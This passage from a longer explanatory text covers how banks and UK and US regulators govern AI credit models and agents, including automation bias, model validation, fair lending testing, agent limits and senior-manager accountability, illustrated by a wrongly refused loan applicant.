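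A supplier might comply by putting a warning about automation bias in its manual, which would be easy to check. But an underwriter can know about the bias and still agree with a wrong score at the end of a long day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the supplier's measures must actually work. A regulator could treat biased decisions as evidence that the measures don't work, but would then have to prove that the decisions were biased.

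A regulator can't tell from one decision whether the reviewer deferred to the system or reached the same conclusion independently. The underwriter who refused the electrician agreed with a score that was wrong, but a careful underwriter might have done the same because the form contained the wrong income. The regulator would need to examine many decisions, and for most refusals nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

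The right answer is even less clear when the concern is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose supplier considers the results fair if women are selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If a firm interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so the system fails its supplier's test. The firm might still judge the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the supplier's threshold. A reviewer who let the result stand may have been biased towards the system or applied a different standard.

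Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical form of proof for now. An expert could review the training materials and check the time stamps for signs of inattention, such as a run of 20 files approved in two minutes. A supplier worried about penalties could design its system to encourage reviewers to disagree with it more often. That might reduce automation bias, but reviewers would also wrongly reverse more decisions, which would harm the bank and its applicants.

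One proposal is for the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures can change as the evidence does. Test cases could give regulators better evidence than a training certificate, because the bank knows the right answer to each one. They still couldn't prove that automation bias caused a particular refusal, and to test for fairness, someone would first have to choose a standard of fairness.

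## How do firms judge a system before and after it goes live?

The underwriter could not have changed the form, however long she spent on the electrician's file. The single box for monthly income came with the system, which the bank had approved before the electrician applied. Banks call the work of checking such systems model risk management. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused.

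The main UK text on this work is SS1/23. It sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects from banks. Its core is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, which cover a model from the day a bank lists it to the day the bank retires it. Suppose the electrician's bank applies these principles to a new machine-learning model that will replace its current loan score.

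### Listing and rating the model

The bank starts by adding the model to its inventory, a list of every model it uses, is building or has retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, how staff actually use it, its known limits and the results of its latest validation, a check by people who did not build it.

A bank has to decide what belongs on the list. The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into an output, so the loan score clearly qualifies. A rule to decline anyone who has lived at their address for less than six months probably doesn't, though it might lead to more refusals than the score. The PRA asks banks to consider treating complex rules like models if they matter to business decisions. This rule isn't complex, so the bank has to judge for itself whether it needs full validation.

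The bank then rates each model to decide how much checking it needs. The rating combines the model's importance, such as the number of customers it affects, with its complexity, such as how hard its results are to explain. The bank cannot decide from customer numbers alone whether a model that sets limits on 200,000 credit cards matters more than one that leads it to close 300 accounts a year. The card model involves more money, but losing an account does more harm to each customer.

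Firms don't always follow their own rating policies. In October 2025, the PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms. Its slides for the meeting, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose policies could, for example, rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while their inventories listed some as low. The PRA also warned that a technique rated low in each portfolio can be a much larger risk if the bank uses it in many portfolios.

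### Building and validating it

The developers write down the data they used, the method they chose and the tests they ran. The PRA wants enough detail for an independent expert to understand the model and reproduce its results. It also wants evidence that the data represent the customers the bank will use the model on. Suppose 8% of the bank's past borrowers were self-employed, but it expects 20% of applicants to be self-employed after it launches a new app. The bank can measure that gap, but it has to judge whether its past self-employed borrowers are a good guide to the self-employed people who will now apply.

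Validators then check the inputs, the theory, the code and the reports that staff will see. They also compare the model with simpler or rival versions. In a common test, developers build the model on part of the past data and see how well it predicts the rest. The PRA warns in its slides that this test can miss a serious problem, because both parts come from the same sample, which may not resemble future customers. Firms also often test models on clean data and then run them on messy data.

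In the electrician's case, for example, the model would look accurate if staff had already checked the incomes in the test data against documents, but nobody would learn what happens when applicants enter their income from their slowest month. A validator who filled in the form herself might notice this problem. Validators therefore have to check whether the whole process is fit for its purpose, as well as whether the model predicts default.

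Firms also have to decide how far to trust tools that explain a model. Two popular ones, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a result. According to the PRA's slides, such tools assume that the inputs are unrelated to one another, which is rarely true of real data. Income and rent tend to rise together, for example, so a tool may attribute the effect of one to the other. Using these tools "is likely to mislead" about which inputs matter, according to the slides. This warning rests on research by PRA staff that was unpublished at the time, and may be too broad for models with only a few weakly related inputs. But if it is right, a bank that uses such a tool to choose the reasons in a refusal notice could give applicants the wrong ones.

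### Approving it with conditions

A committee can reject the model, approve it, or approve it with conditions. At the electrician's bank, the committee might allow the model only for loans below £15,000 and ban automatic refusals of self-employed applicants for six months. The PRA asks banks to consider such restrictions when validators find significant weaknesses.

A validation report can include an estimate of the fall in defaults and a list of what the validators couldn't test, but the committee has to decide whether the expected benefit justifies the remaining uncertainty. The PRA told firms that an older or simpler technique may be the better choice if machine learning brings only a small gain.

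Conditions also need an end date or a test for lifting them. Otherwise the six-month ban might lapse because everyone forgot it, or stay in place long after the bank has fixed the problem.

### Monitoring and retiring it

After launch, the bank checks whether defaults stay within a set distance of the model's predictions. If they don't, staff have to work out whether the model has deteriorated, the economy has weakened or the bank has started to attract different customers, because each calls for a different response.

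Loans take months to go bad, so the bank also needs earlier signs, such as a sudden change in applicants' incomes or in the refusal rate. In its slides, the PRA questions whether a check every six months is enough for a model that recalibrates itself. It also recommends that firms track small changes that add up. Suppose the bank reviews the model only after an update that moves the approval rate by at least one percentage point. Twelve monthly updates of half a point each could move the rate by six points in a year without a review.

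Staff sometimes correct a model's output by hand while they wait for a better version. The PRA wants banks to check these adjustments independently and to treat repeated adjustments for the same weakness as a possible sign that the model is flawed.

Retiring a model takes more than switching it off, because other models may depend on it. If the bank also uses the loan score to set interest rates, removing the score would leave the pricing model without an input. The bank must also judge whether a model with known faults is worse than a replacement with unknown ones. It can keep the retired model on file to compare with the new one. The PRA also suggests approving a fallback model in advance, because an AI model can deteriorate too quickly for staff to repair it.

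### What effective challenge requires, and how it fails

Every step of this cycle depends on someone who can find a fault and get the bank to fix it. Supervisors call this effective challenge. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve wrote that it depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". If any of these is missing, the bank can hold the required meetings and complete the forms without improving the model.

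A validator whose bonus depends on how much the bank lends has a reason to overlook a model's faults. Large firms try to prevent this by dividing the work into three lines. The first line is the business that runs the model, the second is the risk and compliance staff who challenge it, and the third is the internal auditors who check whether both are doing their jobs. The PRA expects validators to have separate reporting lines from the people who build and own the models.

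Independent reviewers may lack the skill to check the model. A validator who has spent her career on simple credit scores might accept a neural network's test results because she doesn't know what else to ask for. Another might delay safe and dangerous models alike because she can't tell them apart. Participants at the Bank of England's AI roundtables said a shortage of AI skills might be one reason second-line staff were cautious, though they disagreed about whether the caution was excessive.

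Someone with the right skills and incentives can still lack influence. Suppose the bank asks her to review the new model three days before launch, after it has already paid for the advertising. She reports that the model misreads irregular incomes. The committee grants a three-month exception so the launch can go ahead, and renews it four times. The PRA says exceptions to the rules on model use should be temporary, but each renewal can look temporary when the committee considers it on its own.

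Suppliers can also make a system harder to judge by keeping its code, data and method secret. The PRA expects a bank to make sure that the supplier of a bought model has validated it to the bank's own standards, and to monitor how it performs on the bank's own customers. Most UK firms in the 2026 survey relied on assurance from suppliers for their most important bought systems, so many validators may be checking documents that the supplier wrote.

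A bank can't easily tell from its records whether its validators challenge models effectively. If they never reject a model, they may be weak, or developers may be fixing faults before the review. The bank could test its validators much as it tests its underwriters, by giving them a model with a planted fault. Even perfect challenge would leave some risk, so the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises US national banks, advised banks to limit how they use models, monitor performance and supplement the models' results with other information.

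### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out these ideas in guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the guidance applied as appropriate to all banking organisations the Federal Reserve supervised, taking account of their size and use of models. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

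The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but the agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say it may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually complex or widespread. They also say supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

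SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or other content, or to AI agents. The agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their own governance. If a US bank used an agent to gather the electrician's documents and a conventional model to score her, the guidance would cover the model but not the agent that supplied its data.

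The agencies also now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than their 2011 wording of adverse consequences "including financial loss". A bank that considers only its own finances could conclude that wrongly refusing good borrowers is a small risk, although consumer and discrimination law still applies to those refusals.

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and covers models of every kind, "regardless of technology". Its weakness is that it applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses. Insurers, smaller banks without that permission and UK branches of foreign banks fall outside it, though the PRA invites the excluded banks to use the principles.

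The latest changes are small. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified, with effect from 23 April, that firms don't have to meet SS1/23 to get permission to use internal models, and that they have 12 months to comply after they first get permission. Firms with that permission now also assess their stress-test models against SS1/23.

| | US, 2011 (SR 11-7) | US, since April 2026 (SR 26-2) | UK (SS1/23) |
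|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banking organisations under Federal Reserve supervision, in proportion to size and model use | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital |
| If a firm falls short | Supervisors expected firms to meet it | No criticism for that alone; action possible for unsafe practice or a breach of law | Firm assesses itself each year, tells its board and plans repairs; the PRA can ask for the results |
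| Generative AI and agents | Predates their use in banking | Excluded | Included where they meet the definition of a model |
| Independence of validators | Objective, informed people with the right incentives | Enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than structure | Separate reporting lines from developers and owners |

The case for the American change is that a small bank with a few simple models can waste money copying a large bank's procedures. A bank that worries about criticism may also spend time on documents for the examiner instead of on the model. But banks may cut back on useful checks once nobody criticises them for it.

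### Why lenders test for discrimination

The best evidence on how supervision affects such work comes from fair lending, the American term for lending without unlawful discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers experienced in testing financial models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for this work.

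These lenders usually begin by rating how much a model could affect consumers. Staff then review each input. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists, with banned inputs on the red list and those that need more analysis on the yellow. The aim is to prevent disparate treatment, which means basing decisions on a protected characteristic such as race, or an obvious stand-in for it.

Firms also test their riskiest models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice produces unequal results without sufficient business justification. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a group approved more often. Lenders often have no data on applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. Those estimates are imperfect, and participants said that data on characteristics such as disability were much harder to get.

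If the gap is large, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described searching thousands of candidate models, from which the lender picked the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Several participants thought that removing single inputs no longer worked for complex models, which can often reconstruct a missing input from the others.

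Many lenders also prevent the people who build models from seeing data on race, for fear of disparate treatment. As a result, a developer can be told to change a model without getting an analysis of what is wrong with it. One lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can run the tool, because with enough runs they could work out the hidden data.

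Participants said supervision drove this work more than lawsuits did. US financial regulators can send examiners to a lender even when nobody has complained. A lawyer at one lender said the company searched for alternatives and documented the search mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. By contrast, the main US law against employment discrimination depends almost entirely on individual complaints, which rarely expose a pattern across thousands of decisions.

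Supervision also limited what lenders did. An engineer said firms tested mostly for disparities by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics too. Some teams wrote documents to justify a disparity instead of trying to reduce it. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests on conventional models because it was confident it could defend those models as standard practice.

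The interviews show what participants believed drove their work, but they don't measure whether discrimination fell. Black and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. Participants may also have described their employers too favourably. Still, people in different roles gave similar accounts of the importance of examinations, and many had little reason to flatter the regulator.

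After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself may still prohibit disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that it does. If Black and colleagues are right about what motivates lenders, many will now put less effort into finding fairer models, even if the legal risk remains.

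### A fairer model with slightly more defaults

Suppose the electrician's bank tests its new model on 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The model approves 60% of the first group and 78% of the second. An analyst then removes one input, how long each applicant has lived at their current address, and retrains the model.

| | With the input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, first group | 60% | 66% |
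| Approval rate, second group | 78% | 77% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Loans approved | 1,380 | 1,430 |
| Expected defaults | 55 | 59 |
| Expected profit | £728,640 | £745,316 |

The last row uses the bank's usual gain of £800 on a good loan and loss of £6,000 on a bad one. The model without the input has a higher default rate but earns more total profit, because the bank makes 50 more loans and most of those borrowers repay. A bank that refused any increase in the default rate would reject a model that is more equal and more profitable.

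The bank could also lend to more people by keeping the input and loosening its cut-off, so it should compare the two models at the same number of loans. Three or four extra defaults could easily be due to chance. The 4.1% is partly a guess, because the bank has no repayment records for the people its current system refused.

Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whether it is acceptable for the first group to get 60 more loans and the second ten fewer. At the 0.80 threshold the supplier used in the earlier hiring example, this model would fail with the input (0.77) and pass without it (0.86). But lenders in the study by Black and colleagues used different thresholds, and neither figure is fair or unfair in itself.

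According to the study, the business side usually makes this choice. Fair lending staff advise, but an executive can decide that the fairer model isn't worth its cost and accept the legal risk. Some modelling teams rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. An outside supplier found this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. The rise from 4.0% to 4.1% is also 2.5% in relative terms, though firms may measure performance in other ways.

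The developers shouldn't decide alone how much loss of performance is acceptable, because they tend to be judged on accuracy. The head of lending shouldn't either, because she gains from extra profit and bears little of the harm from a wrong refusal. It would be better for the approval committee to set the threshold before anyone sees the results, so that the business can't pick one that its preferred model passes. The committee would record its reasons, and fair lending staff would need the power to take a disagreement to the board.

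Some participants instead wanted a regulator to set the number for everyone. That would end many internal arguments and make lenders easier to compare. But some lenders used the lack of a fixed method to try more effective ones, and a fixed number would encourage lenders to stop searching once they reached it.

### Where the method strains with AI agents

All of this assumes that the bank can describe a model, test it and then use it unchanged for a while. AI agents make all three harder. The loan agent described earlier, for example, might take its steps in a different order for each applicant.

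Suppose the job takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a failure in one step doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Of 1,000 files a day, about 180 would contain at least one failed step. For 99% of files to go through without a failure, each step would need to be about 99.95% reliable. A validator who tested each step separately and found it 99% reliable could easily think the agent was better than it is.

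Real steps are rarely independent. If the agent misreads the electrician's income at an early stage, later steps may repeat the mistake. At the same average reliability per step, more files would be completely correct than if the steps were independent, but the bad ones would contain several errors consistent with one another, making them more convincing to a reviewer. Some failures do no harm, such as a failed search that the agent notices and repeats.

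Validators can't test every route an agent might take. An agent with only two options at each of 20 steps has more than a million possible routes.

Firms raised these difficulties at three roundtables that the Bank of England summarised in February 2026, one each for UK-focused banks, large global banks and insurers. Several participants said their usual approach to validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, wouldn't be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They no longer considered this approach workable or fully effective for the most complex systems.

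They still supported the PRA's framework, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their doubts about validation could serve as an excuse for using systems they don't understand. A bank that can't explain how its agent works can reasonably rely more on testing the results, but then it needs better tests.

In June 2026, members of the AI Consortium went further and suggested that firms test the whole system as well as its parts, because a supplier can update one part without changing the others. Members had noted at the February meeting that suppliers often make such changes at short notice, according to the AI Consortium minutes. An agent could therefore behave differently within days of passing validation, even if nobody at the bank had changed it.

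Members also said firms often give generative AI a high risk rating under SS1/23, which can lead to heavy controls even for modest uses. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the rating. An agent that summarises files for an underwriter might be as complex as one that pays out loans, but it can do far less damage by itself.

The PRA's principles may change to reflect some of this. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank intended to build further on the principles in 2026. It also reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

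### Limits, approvals and records

If a bank can't predict everything an agent will do, it can limit the actions available to it. For example, a bank that uses an agent to refund fees after complaints could cap each refund at £50 and the daily total at £5,000. A fault that nobody noticed for three days would then cost at most £15,000. The bank would also need a cap for each customer, or the agent could pay a £200 refund in four parts.

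Permissions work in a similar way. The loan agent might have permission to read a credit report but not to change an applicant's stated income. At the June meeting, the AI Consortium's co-chairs asked about "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the actions a system takes. In the refund example, the model can propose a payment, but an ordinary program with fixed rules checks the amount and the recipient before any money moves, and the model can't override it. Members said the technical means to build such controls are increasingly well established.

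Limits do nothing about harm that stays within them. An agent that wrongly rejects every complaint never spends a pound.

A bank can also require a person's approval before steps that are hard to undo. This takes far less time than approving every step. At one minute a step, a person would need 20 minutes to check a 20-step file, which is how long an underwriter now takes to review the whole application. But someone has to decide which steps are hard to undo. Paying out £10,000 clearly is hard to undo. Refusing an application can be too, though less obviously, because an applicant who then borrows elsewhere at a higher rate may never come back. The person who approves a step also needs to see the evidence behind it.

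Activity records help people reconstruct what happened. For each file, the bank could keep the data the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the changes it made and the version of the model that was running. One Consortium member suggested in February that tracking a language model's reasoning could help firms see how decisions evolved. That may be useful, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. A record of what the agent did, such as opening last year's tax return instead of this year's, is better evidence.

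Staff can then check a random sample of completed files. If 2% of files contain a serious error, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%. A bank that finds no errors in 300 files can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, provided its checkers would have spotted any errors. Because sampling finds common faults but often misses rare, expensive ones, the bank needs limits or advance approval to guard against the rare ones.

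Agents can act faster than staff can pass a warning to a manager, so a bank could also set a circuit breaker to stop the agent if, for example, its refusal rate reached twice the normal level. If the threshold is too low, the breaker will interrupt good service whenever a busy day looks unusual, and staff may learn to reset it without checking for a problem.

The Consortium's June minutes describe a plan for responding to failures. Staff would identify the type of failure, look for the signals that reveal it, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and apply controls they had chosen in advance. For example, if the loan agent began refusing many more self-employed people, staff might compare a few files with the tax returns and find that the agent was reading the wrong year. They might then stop it from handling applications from self-employed people while it continued with the rest.

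Stopping a system can cause harm too. At the February meeting, some AI Consortium members worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty system could also block payments. Similarly, if the electrician's bank switched off its loan agent and sent all 1,000 of the day's applications to its seven underwriters, they could review only 168.

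## Who answers for a harmful AI decision?

When the electrician won her appeal, her bank learned that one applicant had entered the wrong income. Suppose an analyst there wonders how many others made the same mistake. The bank refused 2,400 self-employed applicants over the past six months. The analyst picks 200 of those files at random, compares the stated income with the account transactions, and finds 30 people who would have got a loan with the correct figure. That 15% rate suggests about 360 wrong refusals in all, though with a sample this small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 240 to 480.

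A designer drew a form with one box for income, a committee approved it, and underwriters accepted the figures. Each was responsible for a task, meaning it was their job. But the head of lending is answerable for the outcome, meaning she has to explain the 360 refusals and put them right, even though she never saw the form. A person or company is liable if a court or regulator can make them pay compensation or penalize them. The bank may be liable for the refusals even if no employee is, and the head of lending may have to answer for them without having broken any rule.

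### Who does what inside the bank

In the first of the three lines described earlier, the lending business usually names a model owner, an employee who answers for one model's purpose, use and results. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board.

An AI committee usually draws its members from several departments and decides whether the bank may use a system. An ethics panel considers whether the bank should use it, but often can only advise. The board sets the overall strategy and decides how much risk the bank will accept. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also expects the board to receive regular information about results.

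The table applies these roles to the case of the wrongly refused borrowers. No rule requires this exact division, and a small lender might give several of the roles to one person.

| Who | Must know | Must decide | Must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | That stated income can differ from account transactions | Whether to question a figure, and when to report a pattern | What she checked and any mismatch |
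| Model owner | Refusal and error rates for self-employed applicants | Whether to pause automatic refusals and change the form | When the problem began and which files it affects |
| Risk and compliance | Whether the sample is sound and which rules the bank may have broken | Whether to accept the repair or demand a halt | Their objections and the owner's reply |
| Internal audit | Whether the other two lines acted on the warning signs | What to investigate | Findings, with a deadline for each repair |
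| AI committee | What the tests before launch left out | Whether the model may keep running, and on what conditions | Its reasons, any dissent and the end date of each condition |
| Ethics panel | Who lost a loan and what that cost them | What to advise about contacting and compensating them | Its advice and whether the bank followed it |
| Head of lending | The size of the harm and the state of the repairs | Whether to reopen all 2,400 files | When she learned of the problem, what she asked and what she did |
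| Board | Whether the harm exceeds the risk it agreed to accept | Whether to change that limit or replace an executive | The information it saw and its decision |

It matters who decides whether to reopen the files, because a model owner with a profit target might prefer to correct the form and leave the old files closed. Reviewing the files at 20 minutes each would take 800 hours, or about 14 working days for all seven underwriters. If each wrong refusal cost the bank £188 in expected profit, as the electrician's did, all 360 cost it about £68,000. An applicant can lose much more from a refusal than the bank does. Someone who borrowed £10,000 elsewhere for three years at 20% interest instead of 10% would pay about £1,760 more.

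Splitting responsibility among many roles can also help people avoid blame. In 2013 a UK parliamentary commission on banking standards found that the three lines of defence had blurred responsibilities and given banks a misplaced sense of security. It also found that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The commission wanted regulators to be able to link each important responsibility in a bank to a named person.

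### What the UK regime requires of senior managers

Parliament largely adopted that idea in the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which began for banks in 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms. The regulators must approve a senior manager before she takes up the role. Her firm also submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what she answers for.

If the head of lending's statement covers retail credit decisions, she can't easily claim later that the model belonged to the data science team. But the regime has no separate senior role for AI, so responsibilities can overlap. The chief operating officer may answer for the bank's technology, and SS1/23 expects banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. All three executives might have to explain the 360 refusals. The bank therefore needs to decide in advance who can stop the model and who must tell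 the others when it goes wrong.

Below this level, the firm itself must certify each year that people in certain jobs, including approving trading algorithms, are fit to do them. Most other staff, including underwriters, must follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence.

Addleshaw Goddard, a UK law firm, describes two grounds on which the regulators can act against a senior manager. Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that

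- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened
- she did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it

Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this reversal of the burden of proof before it took effect.

The regulator can also act if a senior manager breaks the conduct rules. These require her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, she must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. To penalise her for breaking a conduct rule, the regulator must show that she was personally at fault, but it doesn't have to prove a separate breach by the firm.

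A harmful decision is therefore not enough to make a manager liable. Suppose the FCA finds that the electrician's bank breached the Consumer Duty because it never tested the form on people with irregular incomes. In March, the head of lending saw in a monthly report that the refusal rate for self-employed applicants had risen from 30% to 45%. She asked why, and a member of her team blamed the economy. Checking 200 files would have taken about 67 hours. If she instead accepted this explanation without evidence and did nothing until June, the FCA would have a fairly strong case against her.

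If she had instead asked for that check in March and stopped the automatic refusals when she saw the result, she would have a good defence, though the bank could still be liable for the earlier refusals. Under its enforcement policy, the FCA considers what a manager knew or should have known at the time and does not judge her with hindsight, so records are important. A minute saying that a committee "noted" the March report would show that she received it, but not that she questioned it.

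The PRA has applied this test to a failure involving ordinary software. In 2018 TSB, a UK bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed that supplier adequately. The PRA and FCA had already fined the bank £48.65 million. A manager who relies on an AI supplier's word could plausibly face the same criticism.

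### The argument over guidance in 2026

Senior managers know they must take reasonable steps, but they may not know what those steps are for a system that changes often and whose answers nobody can fully explain. MPs on the Treasury Committee addressed this problem in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. They criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for waiting to see how AI developed, which they thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They wanted the FCA to give firms practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they answer for.

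The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI because it thinks flexible rules focused on outcomes suit a fast-moving technology better. In March, responding to the committee, it promised examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The committee published the replies from all three authorities on 16 April, Regulation Tomorrow reports.

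In July, Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, published an assessment of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board had asked him to carry out. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions. No firm argued for changing the SM&CR's model of accountability, but many respondents wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which they said would give them more confidence to use autonomous systems.

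Mills sorts uses of AI by the person's role. The person may use AI as a tool (operator), work alongside it (collaborator), or make the decision after the AI gives a recommendation (consultant). Mills thinks the regime works well for all three. It becomes harder to apply when the person only approves actions that the AI has prepared. When the person only observes a system that acts within set limits, the firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The senior manager still answers for the result, but has less ability to influence it.

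Mills presents this mainly as a problem that will grow by 2030. But when the electrician's bank automatically refuses the applicant at 25%, its staff are already observers in his sense. Such a refusal is easier to investigate than an agent's work, because the bank can rerun the same data through the same version of the model to see what it did. The strain on the regime seems to depend on whether a firm can reconstruct and control its decisions, as well as on how many a person approves.

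Mills also gives a reason to keep personal accountability. If firms compete to adopt AI faster, they might come to treat fines as a cost of growth. An executive whose own career is at risk may be less willing, and FCA rules prevent her firm from paying her fine. But executives who can't tell what regulators want may avoid useful systems. Mills expects better tools for checking models to make the executives' job easier. He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and what evidence of control it expects from firms.

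The FCA published its examples on 19 October. They include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to answer for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. Senior managers don't need to know every technical detail, but they must understand enough to oversee the system and challenge the people who run it. The National Law Review adds that they should seek information and expertise where they need it.

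The head of lending does not need to know how to build a neural network, but she can't excuse wrongly refused loans by saying that only the data scientists understood the model. She also can't wait until launch to ask who owns the risk. Risk, compliance and audit staff need enough expertise to challenge the system and enough authority to intervene. According to The Paypers, the FCA also wants firms to include significant AI failures and near misses in their incident reports.

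The examples are less useful for judging how much she had to do. They don't specify how many files she should have checked in March or how large a rise in refusals should have led her to stop the model. A manager also can't rely on them as a safe harbour, because the FCA calls them illustrative and says they will change. It is also unclear how regulators would divide the blame among her, the chief operating officer and the executive in charge of model risk.

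BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained in November that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects. Lawyers who advise executives have an interest in clear rules that their clients can follow, but the complaint has some merit, since the Treasury Committee had asked about the level of assurance and the FCA answered mostly with general principles. A fixed checklist would have a drawback, though. If the FCA told every lender to check 200 files a month, managers might check 200 and ignore a problem that required checking 2,000. The FCA could reduce the uncertainty without a checklist by publishing worked cases that show what a manager knew, what she did and why that was or wasn't enough.

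The FCA may not want more power to settle these questions. On 13 October, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told the Treasury Committee that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

### How the United States holds firms to account

In the United States, the duties fall mainly on the firm. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, and the guidance on model risk is written for banks. No general federal rule requires a lender to give its regulator a statement naming the executive accountable for each area.

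Regulators can still act against individuals. To ban someone from banking, a federal regulator generally has to prove misconduct that had a harmful effect or brought personal gain, and that involved either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty in 2020 over the bank's sales practices, which included opening accounts that customers had not asked for. An executive who merely failed to ask enough questions about a credit model would be harder to ban.

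In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, though they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only point to the algorithm. Goldman Sachs issued the card and made the credit decisions, so the bank had to answer to the New York State Department of Financial Services in the investigation that followed.

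The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and, in its March 2021 report, found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories, for example if one of them mostly uses a card on the other's account. The department did criticise Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The bank had made customers wait six months before they could ask it to reconsider a credit limit, but it dropped that rule.

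The wait for an appeal harmed trust even though the statistical tests cleared the bank of discrimination. Nobody could have determined from one couple's file whether the bank discriminated, but someone with the authority to investigate Hansson's complaint could have explained the couple's credit limits and corrected them if they were wrong.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Andrea Joy Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts. She alleged that one of its models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. According to her office, Earnest had also automatically refused some people because of their immigration status, had not tested its models for unequal results and had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. Human judgment was part of the alleged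 problem too, because Earnest had trained models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff.

Under the settlement, Earnest had to stop using the college default rate, test its models for unfair results, write rules for governing its AI and report to the attorney general. Earnest settled before any court had ruled on the allegations.

Neither investigation ended in a penalty for a named executive. People inside the firms may still have faced consequences, since firms can dismiss staff or cut bonuses privately. Penalizing the firm avoids a long argument about which executive should have known what, but shareholders pay the penalty, and the public learns little about who could have prevented the harm. In the UK, the FCA could have begun with the responsible manager's statement and asked what she did when she saw the refusal rates.

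### When many people each did a little

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to find one who deserves the blame. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher, named this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computer systems in 1996.

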